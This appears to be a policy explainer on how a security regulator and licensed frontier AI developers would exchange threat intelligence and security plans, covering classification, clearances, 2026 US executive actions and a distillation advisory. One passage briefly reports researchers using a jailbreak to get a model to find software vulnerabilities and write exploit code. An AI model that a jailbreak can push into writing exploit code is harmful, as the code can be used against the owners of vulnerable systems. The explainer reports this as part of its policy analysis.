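# Sharing secrets between a security regulator and licensed AI developers

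## The two flows and the kinds of secret involved

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic spends a great deal of money training one, and the result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model, so foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in copying it. Under one proposed licensing scheme, a developer could build or release a frontier model only while it met a regulator's conditions, which would include guarding the weights. AI "licensees" in this sense exist only in proposals, but operators of nuclear power stations have worked under such a regulator for decades.

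A licence of this kind requires the two sides to share secrets with each other. Government gives the licensee threat intelligence, which is information on who is attacking, what they want and how they work. The licensee gives the regulator a security plan, a confidential description of how it protects its facilities, networks, staff access and model weights.

The developer needs the first flow because on its own it sees only the attacks it catches on its network. An intelligence agency may have read the attackers' messages, or watched the same group break into a chip supplier the year before. Such knowledge changes what a sensible company buys, because stopping criminals who send out fake login pages costs far less than stopping a state that can get an agent hired or tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. A firm that doesn't know which of these it faces will probably prepare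 for the kind of attacker it has already dealt with.

Public documents leave out the facts a regulator most needs to judge a company's defences. A company can truthfully announce that it restricts access to its model weights without disclosing how many people can copy them, whether those people include contractors, or how far hired testers got the last time they tried to break in.

Each flow is also much less useful without the other. A regulator that knew of a new method of attack but kept it secret would fault licensees for failing to stop something nobody had told them about. If it warned licensees but never inspected their defences, it could not tell whether the warnings had helped.

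### What moves in each direction

The traffic is a mixed bag, and the victim of a leak is often someone other than the party that supplied the secret.

| Direction | Item | Who a leak would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Government to developer | Warning that a particular state is targeting the company | The intelligence service, because the attackers learn that someone is watching and change their plans |
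| Government to developer | Technical indicators, such as the addresses of attacking servers or the fingerprints of malicious files | Every organisation that relies on the same indicators, because attackers can switch to new servers and files |
| Government to developer | Name of a suspected employee, contractor or supplier | The suspect, who may be innocent, and whoever supplied the tip, who may be in physical danger |
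| Developer to regulator | Security plan | The developer, and anyone whom a thief could later harm with the stolen model |
| Developer to regulator | Results of break-in tests | The developer, because a good test report doubles as a set of directions |
| Developer to regulator | Weaknesses awaiting repair | The developer, and every other customer of the same faulty product |
| Developer to regulator | Reports of real intrusions | The developer's standing with customers and investors, and the investigation if the intruders learn that someone noticed them |
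| Developer to regulator | Lists of staff who can reach the weights | Those employees, whom a foreign service could bribe or threaten |

These secrets stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. The address of a hostile server may be worthless within two weeks. A weakness stops mattering only once the company has repaired it. The layout of a data centre stays accurate for as long as the building stands, and an engineer named in a counter-espionage file may remain under suspicion for life. A single rule on how long to keep these secrets would therefore protect some for too long and others not nearly long enough.

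Developers also pass some threat intelligence to government, because they can see people trying to misuse their models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to show US agencies its threat intelligence reports before publication, notify the agencies of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and let them test certain new models before release. An unreleased model is also a secret, perhaps the most valuable one on the list. But government testers can get early access without receiving the weights, by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers.

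### The legal categories

Classified information is government information that an authorized official has marked at one of three levels, according to how badly its release could harm national security. The levels are Confidential ("damage"), Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). A reader needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know, which is a finding that their job requires the information. A company needs a facility clearance, separate from its staff's clearances, to receive and hold classified material. Intelligence about foreign hackers usually starts out classified. A developer's security plan usually does not, because a company cannot classify its own papers, and the government can classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produced for it.

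Agencies also protect much information without classifying it. The general category is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Nobody needs a clearance to receive it. President Obama created the category by executive order in 2010 to replace more than a hundred labels that agencies had invented for themselves, of which "For Official Use Only" is the best known. Congress has created some narrower and stricter unclassified categories, including Safeguards Information, which covers the security of nuclear facilities and materials.

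A trade secret is a company's property and carries no government marking. Under federal law, business or technical information qualifies if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner can sue someone who steals it, and a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. These rules protect the owner's commercial interest and do not stop the owner from publishing the secret, even if the details would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

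The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) sets the opposite default. Anyone, American or not, may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify withholding them. The Act covers only agency records, so a security plan that the developer keeps to itself can't be requested. Once the developer sends a copy to its regulator, that copy can be requested, and an exemption might not protect it. Even if the plan is the developer's trade secret and the agency's copy is CUI, a journalist or a foreign competitor could still file a request for it.

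### Where US law stands in December 2026

No federal statute requires a licence to build or release an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-AI laws, but according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The nearest federal equivalent of a licensing process is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's cyber capabilities and a classified benchmark. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.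 The order makes this access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements, but doesn't name the legal category that would supply them. It also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and fix software vulnerabilities together. All of this is formally voluntary, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

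Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released that week. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The order relied on export-control powers and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

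Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. This is a discouraging precedent for passing warnings from government to developers, because the developer received the order first and had to work out the reason afterwards. Anthropic later explained that the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had induced Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls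 on June 30. By July 1 Anthropic had restored access to both models, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users.

The argument that this was not licensing starts with the text of the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. It warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, a concern that would make little sense if the scheme were compulsory. A commentary at Just Security, written before the June 12 directive, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly frustrate any attempt. Anthropic's conduct also partly fits this reading. It had been working with officials on the order's approach for weeks, and it chose to fix the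 problem with them rather than sue.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. Its best evidence is OpenAI's behaviour two weeks after the directive. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The company complied even though it said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records. The administration approved the wider launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime,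 so the complaint does not come only from the president's opponents.

There was also a licence in the literal sense. Export-control officials can notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs an export licence, and HSF Kramer sees this practice as part of the background to the June letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

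The critics describe the incentives better. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening will not feel free to skip a voluntary review. But the government has less leverage than it seemed to have in June. Its letter applied to foreign users, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. Another such letter might cut a developer off from its foreign customers and engineers, which would hurt it badly, but leave the model on sale at home.

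The order and the directive also do not make a developer's own security a condition of release. The order's benchmark measures what a model can do to other people's computers, and the June dispute was about a jailbreak. Officials may have put security conditions into the framework they completed in August, but they have not published it. A statute would at least have to set out what an agency may demand. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the contrast with the European Union, whose AI Office has published legal powers to request documents and evaluate models. Developers are still wary of giving the office access because it is a regulator. Anthropic has also asked for a statutory process, and accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases.

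Several bills would supply parts of one. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This requirement is closer to a register than a licence, because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the provision gives officials no grounds for refusing one.

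The bill would require developers to publish how they secure their weights. They could black out passages to protect national security or their own cybersecurity, provided that they sent the full version to a new under secretary of commerce. They would also have to report unauthorised access to the weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, and the under secretary could share these reports only with staff who had a specific need to know. These provisions would give the second flow a statutory basis. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

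A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to a true licence. It would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* covers a bill that addresses the first flow, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance on protecting them from foreign theft, sabotage and espionage.

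Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale tells AI companies to review their past dealings with government and prepare for inquiries from early in the session. On November 19 the office of Representative Sara Jacobs announced an outline for a bipartisan bill, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The president could still veto any such bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to favour light-touch rules. The administration would be hard to persuade to accept a mandatory licence, since its own order disclaims one.

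## How government threat intelligence reaches an AI developer

The government can warn a company about spies without any licensing law. The usual obstacle is that the warning is classified and almost nobody at the company is allowed to read it.

Suppose an officer in a foreign intelligence service secretly works for the CIA. He tells his handler that colleagues are cultivating an employee on the team that runs an American AI lab's training computers. The employee has debts and has twice met a supposed consultant at conferences abroad. The officer doesn't know the employee's name. The CIA writes a Top Secret report and passes it to the FBI, which handles counter-espionage inside the United States. The lab's head of security has never heard of the report, but could probably narrow the suspects to a handful in an afternoon by comparing travel records with access lists.

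Real labs face such threats. Before selling shares in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there, that it expected more of them, and that state-backed actors might pressure existing staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes the filing and also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking the company's AI secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

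### Why the agency hesitates

An intelligence agency protects its sources and methods, meaning the people who supply its information and the techniques that collect it. Suppose a CIA source reports that a foreign intelligence service is running an operation through an employee of an AI lab, and perhaps six of the service's officers know about the employee. If the lab suspends the employee a week after the report, the service will ask which of the six talked. If the report had come from a tapped phone instead, the officers would change phones, and the CIA would lose everything else it was hearing on that line.

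The agency also cannot control what the lab does next. The head of security will want to tell the chief executive, who will want to tell the general counsel, who may well call an outside law firm. The FBI may also want to wait, because it would like to identify the recruiter too, and a suspect who notices new restrictions will probably stop before agents have gathered any evidence.

Agencies also have an incentive to withhold warnings. An agency that loses a source by sharing intelligence feels the loss at once. If it keeps quiet and someone steals the model weights, the company suffers most of the harm, and outsiders may never learn that anybody in government knew of the threat. A licensing regulator would press for disclosure, because a theft from a licensee would be its own failure. But the power to declassify a report belongs mainly to the agency that produced it, so the regulator could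 do little more than ask that agency to release it.

US agencies already have a duty to warn the targets of a few kinds of threat. Since 2015, a directive has required intelligence agencies to warn a person when they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap that person. It does not cover the theft of a company's secrets. For cyber attacks, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 2013 told agencies to produce unclassified reports that identify the target and send them to that target quickly. The recruitment in the invented case involves no hacking, at least until the employee copies something, so neither rule clearly applies.

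### Clearing the company

The most complete way for a government to share threat intelligence with an AI developer is to legally authorize the company to hold secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power stations and fuel plants, sets out a detailed procedure for this in 10 CFR Part 95, its regulation on clearing companies and protecting the classified material they hold.

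A licensee that needs classified information requests a facility clearance. It sends the NRC a plan of its security procedures, a floor plan of the area where it will handle the information, and details of its foreign owners and creditors. The NRC then considers whether a foreign interest has the power to steer the company in a way that could expose secrets, even if it has never used that power. The NRC also reviews security at the site. The company submits its key managers for personal clearances and appoints a US citizen on its staff as facility security officer. To save time, the NRC can accept a clearance that another authorised agency has already granted, or issue an interim one while the full investigation continues.

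The senior manager and the security officer must hold clearances at the facility's level. Other directors and executives may go without if the board formally resolves to exclude them by name and affirms that they hold no position from which they could harm the company's handling of classified work.

Each employee then needs a background investigation, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The NRC issues two grades of personal authorisation, "L" and the more demanding "Q", and intelligence information requires a Q. The licensee must keep the papers in a safe or a locked steel cabinet in an approved place, and cannot move them to another room without prior consent. It must also renew the facility clearance every five years.

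An AI regulator could copy most of this, but some parts would fit badly. Part 95 only covers information up to Secret, and the NRC does not forward Top Secret information to licensees, so even a fully cleared nuclear operator could not receive the hypothetical CIA report in its original form. The test of foreign influence would also take longer for AI labs, because they raise money around the world. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A minority stake doesn't necessarily give an investor power over management, but someone would have to read the contracts to find out.

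Under the NRC's definition, people have a need to know if they require the information to perform or assist a lawful government function that the NRC oversees. An unlicensed AI company defending its own property does not obviously meet a similar test. A company whose licence required it to guard its model weights could make the case much more easily.

Most American companies get their clearances through the Defense Department's system, which they can enter only with a sponsor, typically an agency with a contract that involves classified work. The largest AI labs have been able to get clearances because they have sold to the military, but this makes their access to threat intelligence depend on those sales. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies,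 one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence.

A lab that quarrelled with the Pentagon could therefore lose both its contract and the sponsor of its facility clearance. It would then receive intelligence about foreign spies only while someone kept renewing a waiver, even though its model weights would be as valuable to thieves as before. A regulator that could grant facility clearances itself, as the NRC can, would avoid this problem because a developer's licence would make it eligible for one.

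### Reaching people without clearances

Agencies have several ways to share secrets with people who lack a full clearance. The quickest is to brief selected people once. In 2013, when attackers were knocking American banks' websites offline, the FBI gave bank executives temporary clearances, brought them to its field offices and told them over a secure video link who was behind the attacks. A briefing like this can persuade a chief executive to spend money on security. It is much less useful to the staff who must decide how to spend it, because the executive leaves with no documents and is not allowed to repeat what was said.

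An agency can also rewrite the report for a wider audience. Intelligence officers call the new version a tearline, after the line on a printed page that it sits below. In the invented case, a Secret version might keep the name of the lab and the description of the team, but attribute them to "sensitive reporting" and leave out the debts, which perhaps only a colleague of the recruiter would know about. An unclassified version might warn several labs that a foreign service is approaching staff who run training computers, often at conferences abroad. The lab could still act on that warning, for instance by asking the whole team to report such contacts. But it could not judge how much disruption the warning justified, because it could not tell whether the warning came from one drunken remark or from three years of intercepted messages.

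An AI developer may not need to see classified technical signs of intrusion to be protected by them. A cleared internet provider can receive these indicators from the government, load them into equipment in a secure room and block matching traffic for its customers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a programme like this, called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, but it grew slowly. In 2014 the department's inspector general counted two providers and about 40 organisations using the service. Cloud companies might be better suited to protecting AI labs, since they already employ cleared staff and hold many of the labs' models. But a lab might not want such a company watching its traffic with secret equipment, because Amazon and Google also sell their own models, and Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

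Finally, the government can publish the intelligence. American agencies mark such documents TLP:CLEAR, the most open level of the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely recipients may share a document. Stricter colours restrict a document to the organisation that receives it or to the individual recipients.

| Route | Speed | Detail | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility and personnel clearances | Months to set up, then hours | High, up to the level of the clearance | Companies without a sponsor, most foreign nationals, and uncleared engineers |
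| One-time briefing | Days | High, but the listener takes nothing away | Everyone who was not in the room |
| Report with the source removed | Days to months, depending on the agency that owns it | Often enough to act on, seldom enough to judge how reliable it is | Few people, if the new version is unclassified |
| Classified indicators at a cleared provider | Minutes, once the equipment is running | Full for the provider, almost none for the company | Customers of other providers, and anyone facing a human spy |
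| Public advisory | Months or years | Sometimes high on technique, low on who is at risk today | Nobody, and the attackers can read it too |

In the invented case, the best choice is probably for the FBI to brief the head of security in person, at whatever classification level the CIA would accept, and leave an unclassified paragraph for the rest of the company. Public advisories and filtering equipment would do almost nothing against a friendly consultant at a conference.

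### Hard cases

Frontier labs employ many people who are not American citizens, and one of them may run the system that the spies are after. The Defense Department's rules for contractors allow a non-citizen with rare skills a limited authorisation, but it goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information. That person therefore could not see the CIA's report at any level of classification. Part 95 makes an exception for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who may see classified material relevant to their visits if the NRC authorises each of them in writing under an international agreement. A similar arrangement could work between close allies. The British government could clear and brief staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters if the American agency agreed to release the report to Britain.

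Excluding foreign staff from threat intelligence also affects morale. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes concern about xenophobia as the company tightened its security, in an industry where much of the technical talent is of Asian descent. If a rule falls mainly on foreign staff and only citizens may hear the reason for it, the foreign staff may conclude that they are distrusted because of their nationality. Some may leave, perhaps for the country that was trying to recruit them.

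A cleared officer may be unable to explain the security measures she asks for. Suppose she learns from a briefing that a foreign service can take over one make of remote-management card, a component that lets technicians restart servers from a distance. She wants 4,000 of them removed from the data centre. The engineers say that this would delay a training run by six weeks, and ask why. Under rules like the NRC's, she may release classified matter only to people with the right authorisation. She can order the removal without explaining it, or she can invent a pretext such as an audit, but the engineers will soon stop believing pretexts. They may also do the job badly because they don't know its purpose, for example by removing the cards from the main cluster but leaving them in a test laboratory that connects to it.

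The agency could prevent much of this by supplying, with each classified briefing, a list of measures the officer may order and a true, unclassified reason she may give for them. A regulator could go further and require every licensee to make the same change, so that no order would point back to a particular report. It would do this by adding the new technique to its official description of the attacker that licensees must be able to defeat, which nuclear regulators call the design-basis threat.

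A warning about a named employee raises the most difficult questions. Suppose the CIA's source finally learns the name. If the employee is a US citizen or permanent resident, intelligence reports normally mask the name, and officials have to justify revealing it to each new reader. Once the FBI tells the lab, it may ask the lab to leave the suspect in place so that agents can watch, which would mean knowingly letting a possible spy work near the weights. If the lab instead dismisses the employee, and the employee sues for national origin discrimination, the lab cannot produce the report on which it based its decision.

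A tip about an employee may be wrong, because sources exaggerate and two people can have the same name. Someone who loses a security clearance gets a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal, but an engineer whom a lab moves off a project because of a secret tip gets neither and may never learn about the tip. The fairest response is one the lab can undo, such as limiting the employee's access for a fixed period while the FBI investigates. The FBI should also tell the lab how confident it is, since a lab that receives only a name will assume the worst.

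Governments do not contact small companies about threats. A start-up with 30 staff has no classified contract, no sponsor for security clearances and no safe for classified documents, yet it may be the easiest way into a large lab. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* describes a wave of attacks in 2026 on the software and suppliers that AI companies rely on. Google's threat analysts attributed one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea. Thieves also stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Security clearances at the two labs would not have helped Mercor. A licensing scheme that covers only frontier developers would have the same gap unless it let licensees pass some warnings to their suppliers.

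### What AI companies have now

In July 2026 Rebecca Hersman complained that knowledge of how hostile actors seek to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities would "remain locked behind highly classified walls". *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a "pickup game", in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts. It lists proposals from several research groups for a better channel. The government already had some plans of its own.

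The most direct route is section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5. It directs the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack the AI systems, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. They may also include technical support like that for defence contractors. This support could matter most to small companies, because the NSA already gives many contractors free services, including one that blocks connections to known hostile internet addresses.

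The officials had until October 3, 120 days in all. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The memorandum does not oblige them to announce a partnership, and a company that had joined one might prefer not to disclose it. On October 1, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still urging deeper collaboration with industry and warning against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). On October 4, the president announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. It left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that normally passes cyber warnings to companies (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

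Section 4(c) also leaves out CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. An advantage of keeping the work among agencies that own the secrets is that the NSA can decide what to release from its own reports. But the people who examine the labs' models for the government might not know who is trying to steal those models.

Help with "personnel vetting", one of the possible services, could mean advice on how to check references, or that a lab sends the government names and gets back a yes or no. The second would be far more effective against a foreign service that plants or recruits staff. It would also expose thousands of private employees, who never applied for a clearance, to secret judgements of the kind described above, and the memorandum does not describe how they might challenge one.

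Two bills from 2025 would give the NSA a related task by statute. The Senate bill, Todd Young and Mark Kelly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (S. 3202), would have the NSA write guidance on topics including model weights, network access and staff vetting. Most of the guidance would be unclassified, but the NSA would also prepare classified materials for briefing "service providers". The House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), would have the NSA write an AI Security Playbook. In it, the NSA would have to identify which levels of security, if any, would require the government to take a substantial part in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would also describe a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a highly secure government environment. The bill specifies that this part authorises no regulation.

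Neither bill would require anyone to tell a company that it is a target. Both provide for general advice, which a lab could use to plan its defences but which would not have helped the lab in the invented case find the employee. The Senate bill also does not address security clearances for the people who would attend its classified briefings. Congress often passes measures like these as part of the annual defence or intelligence authorisation act, and it is uncertain whether any of this language has become law that way.

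A plan for a dedicated exchange has moved slowly. Many industries, including banking, health care and water, have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies pool reports of attacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the work to DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the center was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

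Part of the delay came from a sensible worry about duplication. The information technology industry already has a centre of this type, IT-ISAC, which argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable because a frontier lab's networks run on much the same equipment as everyone else's, and an attack through a faulty firewall is not specific to AI. However, a general centre would lack a place for the handful of frontier developers to share information about attempts to reach their weights or recruit their staff.

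Government and AI developers can already share some threat intelligence voluntarily. CISA's January 2025 playbook covers how companies and government can share information on AI security. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) covers the launch of GOLD EAGLE, the June executive order's clearinghouse, which is for flaws that AI models find in other people's software. But companies want legal protection before they talk frankly. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that when DHS recently replaced an older council for critical infrastructure, the new charter dropped liability protections that had reassured executives worried about antitrust law and regulators.

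### The distillation advisory

The best public example of a government warning to AI developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, 2026. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a better one, which is common and often legitimate. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale, in breach of the terms of use and "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillers use the model as customers, asking it millions of questions without ever accessing its weights.

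The advisory names the models that several of the firms copied from and explains how they hid. The firms opened fraudulent accounts, shared premium subscriptions across teams, and bought access through resellers that remove information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

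Some of this was not news to the labs, which had publicly named at least four of the six firms before the three agencies did. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Both accusations appear in The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, which covers an April memo in which the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies. Anthropic had also publicly accused Alibaba by April or soon after.

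The advisory also came late, since DeepSeek's campaigns had begun by late 2024, almost two years earlier. The agencies may have spoken to the labs privately much sooner, as the April memo said they would.

The document's main contribution was to combine evidence from different sources. The Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. Anthropic can see a team's requests to its own service but not the same team's requests to OpenAI, which is a competitor. A government agency can collect evidence from both, add its own intelligence, and send the result to many more organisations. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, passed the document to its members within two days in its *Joint Advisory* (2026), though few waterworks are likely to have needed it.

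The agencies also proposed that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web pointed out that a customer whom a provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. A regulator that made this advice a licence condition would have to decide how much evidence a provider needs before altering a customer's answers.

The advisory shows what a government can say publicly when the evidence comes largely from companies' own logs. Publishing it need not have endangered a secret source in Beijing. The advisory is much vaguer about the Chinese government's role, where secret sources would matter most, than about the technique.

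### Hiring people who know

The labs have tried to hire people with some of the knowledge they cannot easily get from the government. The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers at Gladstone AI, which advises federal agencies, had found very weak defences against espionage at some leading labs. The companies have since spent heavily on security. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security, and has a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, on its board. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin's summary of the Financial Times investigation describes this spending and hiring.

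Former officers know how a recruiter picks a target and what a careful employer looks for. They can read new reports only if their current job requires it and their company can sponsor their clearance. But they know whom to call, and old colleagues are more likely to call them back. These contacts may well be the fastest way for a warning to reach a developer. However, some companies cannot afford to hire former officers, and a regulator would find it almost impossible to check whether every developer had received the same warning.

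### Whether sharing works

Most of the evidence concerns technical indicators, such as hostile internet addresses, which are the simplest thing to share. Since 2016 DHS has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which lets the computers of agencies and companies exchange these indicators without anyone writing a report. A 2015 law requires inspectors general to review this kind of sharing every two years. In September 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by about 93% from 2020 to 2022.

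The auditors traced most of this fall to a single federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving data out of its own system. They also faulted CISA for having no proper plan to recruit and keep contributors. A total that depends so heavily on one supplier can recover as suddenly as it fell, so the figure is better evidence of how fragile the system was than of how useful companies found it.

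The volume of indicators shared is a poor measure of their usefulness. An earlier audit by the inspector general, covering 2017 and 2018, found that AIS was growing quickly in both participants and indicators, but users complained that the indicators came with too little context to act on. A company that receives an address with no explanation must either block it, and perhaps cut off a customer, or investigate it from scratch.

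A small trial in 2011 tested whether secret indicators catch attacks that companies would miss. The NSA supplied classified signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks, to internet providers that protected a group of defence contractors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the results. According to the Washington Post, the trial detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two of them came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. The trial was short and the contractors were unusually well defended, so a weaker firm might have gained more. The two extra cases could also have been the most serious. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that threat intelligence is valuable just because it is secret.

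In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a few dozen industry representatives in several critical sectors. Some 98% expected timely and usable threat information from the government to a great or moderate extent, but only 27% said they were getting it. The survey was small and is now very old, but in 2023 the GAO reviewed 14 agencies and found that limits on sharing classified and sensitive information were still among the obstacles. It called for measures of whether sharing achieved anything, because the government could not show which of its many methods worked best.

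None of these studies deals with a case like the employee and the consultant. Nobody outside government can count the recruitment warnings that agencies withheld, and a lab that quietly removes a spy has little reason to publicise it. A security regulator could gather better evidence than the auditors had, because it would inspect the same companies that receive the warnings. It could ask each licensee what it changed after each warning. If a licensee had changed nothing in a year, either it already had the right defences or it could not use what it was told. An inspector with access to both the warnings and the defences could find out which.

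## What a developer's security plan reveals and who already receives one

Some parts of a security plan would do much more damage than others if stolen. A leaked promise to encrypt the model weights would do the company no harm, but a thief could use a list of doors that don't lock to steal the model.

### RAND's five levels

Most people who discuss how well a lab guards its weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each of the scale's five levels lists the measures that would probably stop a certain class of attacker, including the measures from the levels below it.

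| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, antivirus software, a yearly internal review |
| 2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, a break-in test by outsiders |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights, two independent layers of defence |
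| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight layers |

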